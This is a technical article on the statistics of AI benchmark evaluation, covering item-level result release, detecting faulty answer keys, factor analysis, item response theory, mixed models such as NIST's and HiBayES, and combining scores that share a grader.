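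Shared ancestry among models makes some stability checks look better than they are. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU items from the results of 1,000 open-weight models. When they split the models into two random halves, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. But the 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, built from 50 combinations of base family and size. Each half contains close relatives of the models in the other, so the high correlation mostly rules out sampling noise and doesn't show whether the difficulties would hold for unrelated models.

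Changing an item's wording can matter more than changing the models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated a related measure of discrimination for the same MGSM mathematics problems in different languages. The item rankings barely agreed between languages, with an average correlation of 0.10. A problem that separates strong from weak models in English may not do so in Japanese, so anyone who reuses published item statistics needs to know exactly which text the models saw.

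### Finding faulty items

A negative discrimination value is a reason to inspect an item. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea a mathematical basis. It starts from the assumption behind every average score, that the total is a sufficient statistic for a model's ability. If that holds, a more able model must have a better chance on every item, so results on any two items must be positively correlated across models. An item that tends to correlate negatively with the others violates the assumption.

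The team took results from Stanford's HELM leaderboard for nine benchmarks, with between 40 and 91 models on each, and asked experts to inspect the 50 most suspicious items per benchmark. Up to 84% of the flagged items had real flaws. In several, the question and the answer key were correct but the grading was faulty. For example, one item in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, which is $7. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The reviewers judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K items invalid, and in 93% of those the fault lay in the grading, which a reviewer can find only by reading the models' responses.

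Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for items on which stronger models match the answer key less often. For each item, their statistical model compares two explanations of the results, one in which the most able models end up matching the key and one in which they end up contradicting it. They tested a panel of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Excluding items with no single defensible answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgements because people could not review so many items. Its verdicts might share the panel's biases, though removing it from the panel left the results nearly unchanged.

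The number of models matters a great deal for this method. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with fewer models and counted how many of the 100 most suspicious items had a wrong key:

| Models in the panel | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

Truong and colleagues likewise recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Few developers test that many models on one benchmark, so a single developer's data become much more useful once someone pools them with other developers' results.

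Response patterns alone cannot show that an answer key is wrong. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option, the results look the same as they would with a faulty key. Land and Bikel therefore treat their list as a queue for human review. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the flagged answers on preference tests, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, but its total score showed no sign of either.

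### Factor analysis

Discrimination compares each item with the test as a whole, and so takes for granted that the test measures one thing. Factor analysis checks this by looking for groups of items that the same models tend to get right. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes its purpose as separating the variation that items share from the variation specific to each one. The usual formula is

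$$x_{mi} = \mu_i + \lambda_{i1}f_{m1} + \lambda_{i2}f_{m2} + \dots + e_{mi}.$$

Each $f$ is a factor, an unobserved quantity on which models differ, and $\lambda$ is the item's loading, which measures how strongly its result depends on that factor. The first term is the item's average, and the last is what the other terms don't explain. For right-or-wrong results, analysts use the same sum for a transformed probability of success.

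If the factors are uncorrelated and the analyst has standardised the scores, the correlation between two items is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. Two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the first factor and none on any other would correlate at 0.56. An item that loads only on the second factor would correlate with neither. The software estimates the few factors that best reproduce the observed results. The analyst then groups items with similar loadings and reads them to see what they have in common.

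The position paper does this for Task 15 of bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises from 2015. In one item, cats, sheep and wolves are all afraid of mice, mice are afraid of wolves, and Emily is a wolf. The model has to say what Emily is afraid of, and the answer is a mouse. The task should measure deduction, so a model that can deduce should do about equally well whichever animal is the answer. Sorting the items into three clusters by their loadings gave this result:

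| Cluster | Answer "wolf" | Answer "cat" | Answer "mouse" | Answer "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 221 | 225 | 0 |
| Second | 326 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The answer word predicts the cluster for 1,012 of these 1,021 items. Models evidently differ in which animals they tend to name. A model that tends to answer "wolf", perhaps because real sheep fear wolves, scores better on the items where that happens to be right. The analyst chose the number of clusters, so finding three is not informative in itself, but the method doesn't push the clusters to match the answers. The result shows that much of the difference between models on this task comes from a habit unrelated to deduction, though some models may still be able to do the deduction.

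Several members of the same team have since found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method places models and items on a map, where a model does better on items close to it. For each item, they measured what share of its ten nearest neighbours from the same task had the same correct answer, and compared this with the share after shuffling the answers. Yes/no items scored 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance would give one half, about 98% of the neighbours shared the item's answer.

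The Web of Lies task has 122 items whose answer is "yes" and 128 whose answer is "no". The model BgGPT got every "yes" item right and every "no" item wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their average scores are nearly the same, at 49% and 51%, even though they never got the same item right.

How strongly items group by correct answer depends partly on scoring. Luo and colleagues ran 18 open-weight models on 2,399 items from four benchmarks, keeping the prompt the same but scoring either the option's letter or its full text. The grouping was stronger when they scored the letter. When they swapped the letters but left the options in place, models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time, which suggests that the grouping doesn't simply reflect a preference for certain letters.

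Adjusting the scores for these answer habits changes rankings a great deal. Two models, a version of Phi-3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, got 3,253 and 3,239 items right, but on 2,158 items exactly one of them was correct. When the team subtracted the estimated effect of answer habits, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The adjustment is useful for describing how models differ, but there is little reason yet to use it as a corrected score. In the smaller experiment, a similar adjustment across 17 models lowered the rank correlation with the ranking obtained by scoring the options' text from 0.98 to 0.88.

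### Whether subject scores measure separate abilities

The position paper's factor analysis of MMLU-Pro found four main factors that cut across subjects, whereas leaderboards often split a test by subject and present each part as a separate skill. GPT-5 read the 100 items with the strongest loadings on each factor and proposed a description, which the team revised by hand. The team labelled the first factor formal, multi-step quantitative modelling. As the team had predicted, models' scores on those items correlated with their scores on GPQA and on Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad mathematics. The paper treats the labels as exploratory, which seems right, since it is easy to think of plausible names for four groups of 100 items.

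Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested the subject labels of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. They used 513 multiple-choice items, and no model answered 85 of them correctly. On the rest, subject labels accounted for 3.5% of the variation in the leading components of the results. This may be noise, because simulated exams that measured only one ability gave 3.1% on average, while those that measured clearly distinct abilities usually gave a larger value. However, the rankings of the models in different subjects had a median correlation of 0.43, and fewer than 1% of the simulated single-ability exams gave a value that low. Subjects may therefore matter somewhat, but 29 models were too few for the standard method of testing for such a structure.

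Results from many more models give a clearer answer and show only small differences between subjects. Paquin and Jain estimated that ability on MMLU's science and mathematics items correlates at 0.965 with ability on the other items. Someone who picked the 50 models with the best overall scores would miss 11 of the 50 best at science and mathematics. They would also miss about 7 of the 50 best on a random set of items of the same size, so the subject explains only part of the difference.

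Researchers can run a coarser factor analysis on summary scores alone. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that explains 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one earlier study that found three separable factors in 29 models and another that found a general factor explaining 66% of the variance. Summary scores can show that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at others, but not that a benchmark rewards a habit of answering "wolf", because that pattern lies within a single score.

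### The case for release

The position paper uses these examples to argue that item-level release should be the default whenever law and ethics permit. A claim about a model's reasoning depends on the test actually measuring reasoning, and researchers can check that only with the items and responses. A common format would save research groups from each collecting and cleaning the same data, and would let regulators check a developer's claims. The paper suggests staged or restricted release to address contamination, and shared conversion tools to reduce the extra work.

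Its own analyses are illustrations on selected tests, and one of these, bAbI Task 15, is old and simple. The other studies give stronger support, because they found wrong answer keys, faulty graders and answer habits in benchmarks that developers still quoted or had quoted until recently. Many of these studies used item-level results that two organisations had already published. Truong and colleagues used Stanford's data, while Luo and colleagues, Paquin and Jain, and the 5,055-model analysis in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The Hugging Face leaderboard covers open-weight models, so its data are much less informative about the commercial models that most people use.

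Researchers without item-level results have to produce them. Sharma and colleagues ran 37 models on Humanity's Last Exam and had to drop eight because too many responses were missing, often through failed requests or empty outputs. If the developers of those models had published their item-level results, the team might have had enough models for the standard test. Land and Bikel deposited the responses and justifications from their 114 models in the Every Eval Ever repository, so a benchmark's maintainers can add new models and repeat the search for wrong answer keys without rerunning the original models.

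## Statistical models that explain how the results arose

An analyst with a complete table of item-level results still has to decide what to estimate. In *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), Ted Sanders of OpenAI gives the example of a GPQA Diamond result with 3 topics, 150 questions and 10 responses to each question. The sample size could be 1,500, 150 or 3, depending on what the error bar is meant to cover. Gelman, a statistician, says in the same post that a fuller account of uncertainty needs an explicit or implicit model of how the data came about.

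### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

NIST's February 2026 report AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the items in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, its performance on all items like them. Evaluators often merge the two. A developer who wants to know whether an update made a model worse on a fixed set of tasks needs benchmark accuracy. Anyone who concludes from GPQA that a model is good at science is making a claim about generalised accuracy.

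With the same number of runs on every item, the ordinary average estimates both, but the standard errors differ. Suppose a model attempts ten items four times each:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs out of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The average is 70%. The variance within items, W, is the variance of the four scores on each item, averaged over all ten items. The variance is 0 for the six items where every run had the same result, 0.25 for items 6 and 9, and 0.33 for items 7 and 8, so W = 0.117.

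To find the variance between items, start with the variance of the ten item averages, which is 0.136. Some of that is only the luck of having four runs per item, which contributes W/4 = 0.029. Subtracting it leaves B = 0.107. With n items and K runs per item, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nK}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalised}} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}.$$

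Only W appears in the first formula, because the items are fixed and only the runs vary randomly. The second formula also includes the random variation from which ten items were chosen. The standard errors are 5.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 11.7 points for generalised accuracy. Treating the 40 responses as independent would give 7.2 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and too small for generalised accuracy.

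More runs help the two estimates to very different degrees:

| Runs per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 10.3 |

To get the last column much below 10 points, the evaluator has to write more items. How soon extra runs stop helping depends on the split between B and W. For right-or-wrong results, the score determines only their total, which is p(1 − p), where p is the generalised accuracy. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Using four runs instead of one then halves the variance, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

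Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of W. In the same case, with true/false questions, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so its chance of success on each item becomes 0 or 1. B rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is as large as before, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. The average score can also shift. If the chances of success were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it would go from 67% to 75%.

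NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. Some doubt about generalised accuracy also remains whatever formula is used, because its standard error assumes that the items are like random draws from a wider population, and nobody has a list of all possible science questions to draw from. If the question writers kept only questions that older models got wrong, the benchmark would be a skewed sample and the standard error would not reflect this.

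### Building the model step by step

The simplest model from the report's first section gives every run the same chance of success, and it fits the ten items badly. At 70% per run, about 2.4 of the ten items should have four correct runs, and the chance that at least one item has none is below 10%. In the table, five items have four correct runs and one has none.

A better model needs separate terms for the model and the item, and those terms have to combine into a probability between 0 and 1. The usual solution is to add them up on the log-odds scale. Write $a_m$ for the ability of model m:

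$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_m.$$

An ability of 0 means a 50% chance of success, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. Next, subtract a difficulty $b_i$ for each item:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m - b_i.$$

A high value of $b_i$ means a hard item, the reverse of the previous section's measure, the share of models that answer correctly.

The statistical model treats item difficulties as draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma_b$, which the analyst also estimates using the data. This pulls extreme items towards the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. If the analyst estimated each difficulty separately, an item with four correct runs out of four would look infinitely easy. The distribution also covers items that nobody has written yet, so the analyst can calculate generalised accuracy by averaging the chance of success over it. For an AI model with ability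 1 and difficulties with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, generalised accuracy is about 68%, compared with 73% on an item of average difficulty.

Domains come last. Chemistry items may be harder than physics items for everyone, and a particular model may be unusually good at chemistry. With d(i) for the domain of item i, the full model is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m + g_{m,d(i)} - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(\beta_{d(i)}, \sigma_b^2), \qquad g_{md} \sim N(0, \sigma_g^2).$$

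$\beta_d$ is the average difficulty of domain $d$, and $g_{md}$ is the advantage or disadvantage of model $m$ in that domain. This is a generalised linear mixed model. It is linear because the terms are added together, generalised because they are added on a transformed scale, and mixed because some terms are fixed, such as the abilities, and others are random, such as the item difficulties. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the recorded responses, averaged over the distributions of the random terms. Analysts can also add nuisance parameters, such as a grader's error rate, and share them across several evaluations.

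### Item response theory

Without the domain terms, the formula is the simplest form of item response theory. This family of models from educational testing relates the chance of a correct answer to the examinee's ability and the item's properties. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) shows how to apply the theory to AI, with tasks as the items and AI systems as the examinees.

If every model attempts every item, this one-parameter version ranks the models exactly as their average scores do. It is more useful when models have attempted different items, because it accounts for how hard each model's items were. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used it for this purpose when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, fitting the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). On CAISI's ability scale, an extra 200 points triples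 the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

These figures also depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI weighted five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests (97% to 92% on one of them) but trailed it on the cybersecurity test (32% to 46%). An analyst who gave more weight to mathematics would have found a smaller gap from the same results.

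A two-parameter version gives each item a slope as well:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \lambda_i\,(a_m - b_i).$$

The slope measures discrimination and works like the loadings in the previous section's factor analysis. Once the slopes are known, the ability estimate depends on the sum of the slopes of the items that the model got right. A correct answer on an item with slope 2 counts four times as much as one on an item with slope 0.5, so two models with the same accuracy can get different abilities. *Position* (2025) warns of this, and argues that average accuracy and item response theory embody different theories of what a capability is, and that evaluators who switch between them without saying so risk being misread. The evaluation group METR uses a related formula for its time horizons, measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people.

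### NIST's test on 22 models

NIST compared three methods on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier models. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The first method used the average score and the usual formula for its standard error. The second, which NIST calls regression-free, used several runs per item, much as in the ten-item example. The third was a generalised linear mixed model.

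On GPQA Diamond, the three methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method's intervals were much wider than the regression-free ones because they included uncertainty from sampling the questions, which benchmark accuracy treats as fixed. For generalised accuracy, the simple method was valid but had the widest intervals, followed by the regression-free method and then the mixed model. The mixed model needs extra assumptions to produce narrower intervals, and NIST claims this gain only when the model is well specified.

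The mixed model also estimated the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions were harder for these language models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates, so either people and language models find different questions hard or the labels are unreliable. A buyer who wants to test a model on hard questions would do better to choose them by estimated difficulty than by label.

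In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on both Penguins in a Table, which tests reading small tables, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether an argument is valid. Scores varied more between questions on the penguin task, and more between runs of the same question on Formal Fallacies. An evaluator who wants to estimate generalised accuracy more precisely would therefore do better to add questions to the penguin task but extra runs to Formal Fallacies.

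### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute's approach, HiBayES, is Bayesian, so the analyst states a prior for every unknown quantity. The software then draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the priors and the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the method as suited to nested evaluations, where runs belong to items, items to tests and tests to domains. A shorter summary from UK AISI, also titled *HiBayES*, gives cost as a main motive, since a single agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens and evaluators often have little data.

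The first demonstration used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The mixed model estimated accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Ordinary 95% intervals for the same data are nearly identical, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, so the mixed model gained almost nothing here, because there is little left to gain with thousands of items. The paper reports that ordinary standard errors were much narrower than the mixed model's intervals, but it compared single standard errors with 95% intervals.

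The model did change the overall score. Averaging all the items gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning items, whereas the model put overall performance midway between the two domains. The paper treats the higher figure as an overestimate, but that figure describes performance on this mixture of items, while the lower one describes performance on an average domain. Averaging the two domain scores gives 65.5% without a model.

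The model adds an interval for performance on an average domain, but that interval depends heavily on the prior. Under the paper's prior, the spread between domains is almost certainly below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, yet the two observed domains are 1.8 apart. Two domains provide little information about the spread, so a wider prior would make the interval much wider. Readers can see this only because the paper prints its priors. The paper responds to the common complaint that priors are subjective by pointing out that the analyst states the choice openly, so others can criticise it.

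In the second demonstration, GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a data science test and on a test of yes/no questions, and ordinary t-tests gave the same result. The third showed a clearer benefit. Luettgau and colleagues tested four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, and collected 11,650 results, with ten runs per task in each condition. On most tasks the models either always passed or always failed, which an ordinary binomial model describes poorly. A beta-binomial model lets the chance of success differ from one set of runs to the next, so it can produce many rates near 0 and 1. The beta-binomial model scored better on a measure of how well a statistical model should predict new data. Including the reasoning-effort setting also improved the score. That setting helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but did not clearly help o1 on hard tasks.

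None of these demonstrations tests the method on a small sample with a known right answer. Such a test would be the most direct way to check the claim that it works with fewer than 20 results. The paper also counts two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky because a model with very few results has a wide interval, which will contain many other models' intervals whatever its true ability.

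### Agents and graders

Items are one source of luck among several. An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted mixed models to 29,923 public results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. They measured how reliably each benchmark ranks the models, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

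$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model×task}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model×scaffold}}}{s} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{ns}}.$$

The V terms are variances, n is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. As n grows, the second and fourth terms in the denominator approach zero, but the third does not change.

Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the nine benchmarks. For the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153. On the same data, reliability for ranking complete agents, each with a particular model and scaffold, was between 0.94 and 0.99. The rankings are therefore much more reliable for choosing an off-the-shelf agent than for comparing the underlying models. However, most benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the estimates of how much scaffolds matter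 are rough. The estimated agreement between two scaffolds on the ranking of models on Online-Mind2Web was 0.15, with an interval from nearly 0 to 0.58.

Language models that act as graders raise a similar problem. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), only adding graders, not items, reduces the variance that arises when a grader favours some systems over others. The paper uses three runs for each combination of system, item and grader, because with one run an analyst cannot tell a real interaction between the three from noise.

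*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, prompt wordings and repeated runs as random draws, so their contribution shrinks as an evaluator collects more of them. It treats temperature and scoring method as fixed choices. Collecting more data at one temperature does not reduce the effect of choosing it, so the paper recommends reporting how the result changes under other temperatures and scoring methods.

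### When the model is wrong

Miller's averages require no assumption about how difficulties are distributed or whether a test measures one ability. Kuhn and Couch found that approach too narrow and fitted a statistical model to a small data set, in which three language models each attempted 25 programming tasks three times. Each attempt was graded incorrect, partially correct or correct. Averaging these grades requires deciding what a partially correct answer is worth, whereas Kuhn and Couch's statistical model uses only the order of the grades. They estimated that the odds of a better grade were 1.73 times as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT-4.1, with an interval from 0.92 to 3.26. A Bayesian version gave nearly the same estimate and a 92.1% probability that Claude 4 Sonnet is better.

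Whether such models beat averages depends on how well their assumptions match the data, and many favourable tests use data that match by design. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds that item response theory recovers the true ranking better than averages when many results are missing. But its data are simulated from the two-parameter formula, with 8 to 12 systems and 4 to 8 items, and the paper does not claim that real benchmarks follow that formula. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher test, with 18,000 simulated conditions modelled on six real benchmarks. The traditional fitting methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones gave unreliable rankings and item statistics when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are common in AI,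 where an evaluator may test a dozen models that fall into a strong group and a weak one.

Hardy and colleagues provide one of the few checks against outside results. They compared their mixed model's ability estimates, and the simple average of the benchmark scores, with rankings on four benchmarks that they had not used to fit the model. The average rank correlation was 0.79 for the mixed model and 0.46 for the simple average, and the mixed model did better on all four benchmarks. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because three of the comparisons involved only six or seven AI models and the intervals for the two methods overlapped every time.

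The assumption of a single ability often fails. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to explain most of the differences between them: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A single "safety" ability would not distinguish a model that refuses nearly everything from one that is careful about facts. The usual formula also assumes that items are not linked in ways that ability does not explain, but they may be, like the DROP questions that share a passage. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption is more doubtful for some AI benchmarks.

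An analyst can sometimes find such a failure by adding a term and seeing what changes. Luo and colleagues found that yes/no items with the same correct answer clustered together on their map of models and items. Adding terms for each model's tendency to favour certain answers reduced the clustering score from 0.96 to 0.37, and letting those tendencies differ between tasks reduced it to 0.11, close to chance. Positions on the map still helped to predict held-out responses, so a single ability plus these tendencies did not fully explain the results.

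The GSM-Symbolic benchmark contains 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with new names and numbers. Its creators reported a consistent drop in accuracy across 25 models and concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and fitted a mixed model to each, with a term for the variants and a random difficulty for each original question. Only eight models showed a significant change in accuracy. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the team added a term for that, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

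Długosz and colleagues first fitted each model once and used the standard formula for significance. Some fits failed to converge, so they switched to refitting on 2,000 random samples of the questions. The two methods disagreed in several cases, including some where the first fit had converged without warning, and the first method found significant results for two more models. Their statistical model lets questions differ in difficulty but assumes that new names and numbers have the same effect on every question. That may be why the first method overstated significance, since resampling whole questions allows the effect to vary between them.

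The result weakens the original claim but does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a test on one model can easily miss a drop of a few points. One statistical model fitted to all the results could account for many models' scores dropping together, which 20 separate tests cannot do. Since the team published its code, someone else could build such a model.

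### What a published model must include

A reader who has only the estimates from a mixed model cannot tell whether its assumptions were reasonable. To check the analysis, or change it, a third party needs:

1. The formula, with the distribution of every random term. Długosz and colleagues need only one line for theirs, `Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)`, in a notation that common statistical software reads directly.
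2. A definition of each parameter, with its scale and zero point. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 1.2 means nothing until the analyst says where zero is. Kuhn and Couch's figures, for example, are differences from GPT-4.1.
3. The priors, for a Bayesian model. UK AISI's *Statistical Models*, part of the documentation for the HiBayES software, lists two versions of one three-level model that differ only in the priors for the spread between groups.
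4. Exclusions, with reasons. Luettgau and colleagues used only the first run of each item in their first two demonstrations, and someone who used every run would get different intervals.
5. The code, the software version and the fitting method. HiBayES works directly on Inspect logs, but UK AISI's *Getting Started* warns that the package is still in development and its functions will change, so the same instructions could give different results a year later.
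6. The fitted values of all the parameters, including those of the items. With these, an evaluator can select items for a shorter test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items, chosen one at a time to suit the model under test, were enough for several safety benchmarks. Bayesian analysts should also publish the simulated draws, because the uncertainty of the gap between two abilities depends on how the two estimates vary together.
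7. Checks of fit. These include signs that the fitting process converged, a comparison of the real results with results simulated from the fitted model, and the estimates under other reasonable formulas or priors.

Hardy and colleagues come close to this list. They released their code and data and tested whether their conclusions held under a different link function, fitting method and prior, and with each benchmark left out in turn. Official evaluations have so far released less. The page on DeepSeek V4 Pro gives the formula, the domain weights and the intervals for four models, but not the score on each task, the item difficulties, the code or any check of the statistical model's fit. CAISI said in May 2026 that it planned to release a fuller description of the method. When CAISI and UK AISI later evaluated Kimi K3, they estimated its cybersecurity ability from a single benchmark of 41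 tasks and reported a wider interval for it than for the other models. Outsiders would need the fitted difficulties to work out how much of that estimate came from the 41 tasks and how much from the statistical model.

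## Combining results from separate evaluations

A buyer or regulator often has several scores for one model and wants a single estimate. The usual method is the inverse-variance average, which weights each score by one over its squared standard error. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026), in *Introduction to the VERaiPHY Initiative*, a statistics primer for physicists, give it as

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}}.$$

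Suppose one evaluator reports 70% with a standard error of 2 points and another reports 76% with a standard error of 4. Weighting each score by one over its squared standard error gives weights of 1/4 and 1/16, so the first score counts four times as much as the second. The weighted average is 71.2%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. No other weighted average has a smaller standard error, provided both evaluators measured the same quantity and their errors are independent.

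### Two evaluators, one grader

Separate evaluations are often not independent because evaluators share tools. Suppose two evaluators test a model on different questions but use the same language model to grade the answers. Each score has a standard error of 2 points from chance, and 3 points of uncertainty because nobody knows exactly how generous the grader is. The total uncertainty in each score is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 points.

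A reader who sees only the two totals and treats them as independent gets a combined standard error of 3.6/√2, or about 2.5. But a generous grader raises both scores, so averaging them does nothing to remove its error. Only the chance part shrinks:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{2} + 3^2} = \sqrt{11} \approx 3.3.$$

The mistake gets worse as more evaluators use the same grader:

| Evaluators | Totals treated as independent | Correct figure |
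|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

If the evaluators had used different graders with unrelated errors, 2.5 would have been right. If the whole 3.6 had come from the shared grader, the second evaluation would have added nothing and the answer would be 3.6. Readers can't tell from the totals alone which case applies, so both evaluators have to publish the 2 and the 3 separately and name the grader.

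With those components, a reader can fill in a covariance matrix, which has each score's variance (here 13) on the diagonal and the shared part (here 9) elsewhere. Grosso and colleagues give the general formula for the standard error, which uses the inverse of this matrix and again yields √11.

The same formula can correctly give a score a negative weight. Suppose that the grader's generosity moves the first score by 3 points and the second by 6, perhaps because the second test has more open-ended answers, and that each score has 1 point of chance error. The best weights are then 1.73 and −0.73. If the scores are 70% and 74%, the estimate is 67%, below both. The second test is more sensitive to the grader, so its higher score suggests that the grader is generous and that both scores are too high. The standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 3.2 for the first score alone.

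Two evaluators who run the same benchmark also share its questions. In the ten-item example from the previous section, four runs per item gave a standard error of 11.7 points for generalised accuracy. If a second evaluator adds four runs per item, the inverse-variance formula gives a combined standard error of 8.3 points, but the correct figure is 11.0 because both evaluators used the same ten items.

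### Systematic uncertainty

Physicists distinguish statistical from systematic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from having a limited number of observations and shrinks as the evaluator collects more. Systematic uncertainty comes from problems with the method, such as an imperfect instrument or a doubtful assumption, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily reduce it.

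In *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, Seryakov uses a ruler to explain the difference between statistical and systematic uncertainty. Measuring the side of a cube many times reduces the statistical uncertainty, but it doesn't correct an error in the ruler. Seryakov once bought two rulers whose centimetres had different lengths.

Seryakov also tested whether an opponent's name changed how Llama 3.1 8B bet on a poker hand. A first test with one male and one female name suggested that the model was sexist, but a test with ten names suggested instead that it treated particular names differently. Seryakov made 400 runs per name, plus 1,000 with no name. When the temperature changed from 0.7 to 1, the model favoured different names, and some effects changed direction. More runs at 0.7 would have narrowed the error bars but not shown that the results depended on temperature.

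Seryakov suggests either varying such a condition and adding the resulting change to the uncertainty, or restricting the conclusion to the conditions tested. There is no general formula for how much to add, and physicists call estimating it an art. This is one reason why a systematic uncertainty is more useful when the evaluator lists it separately. A reader who thinks 3 points is too little for the grader can then replace that number.

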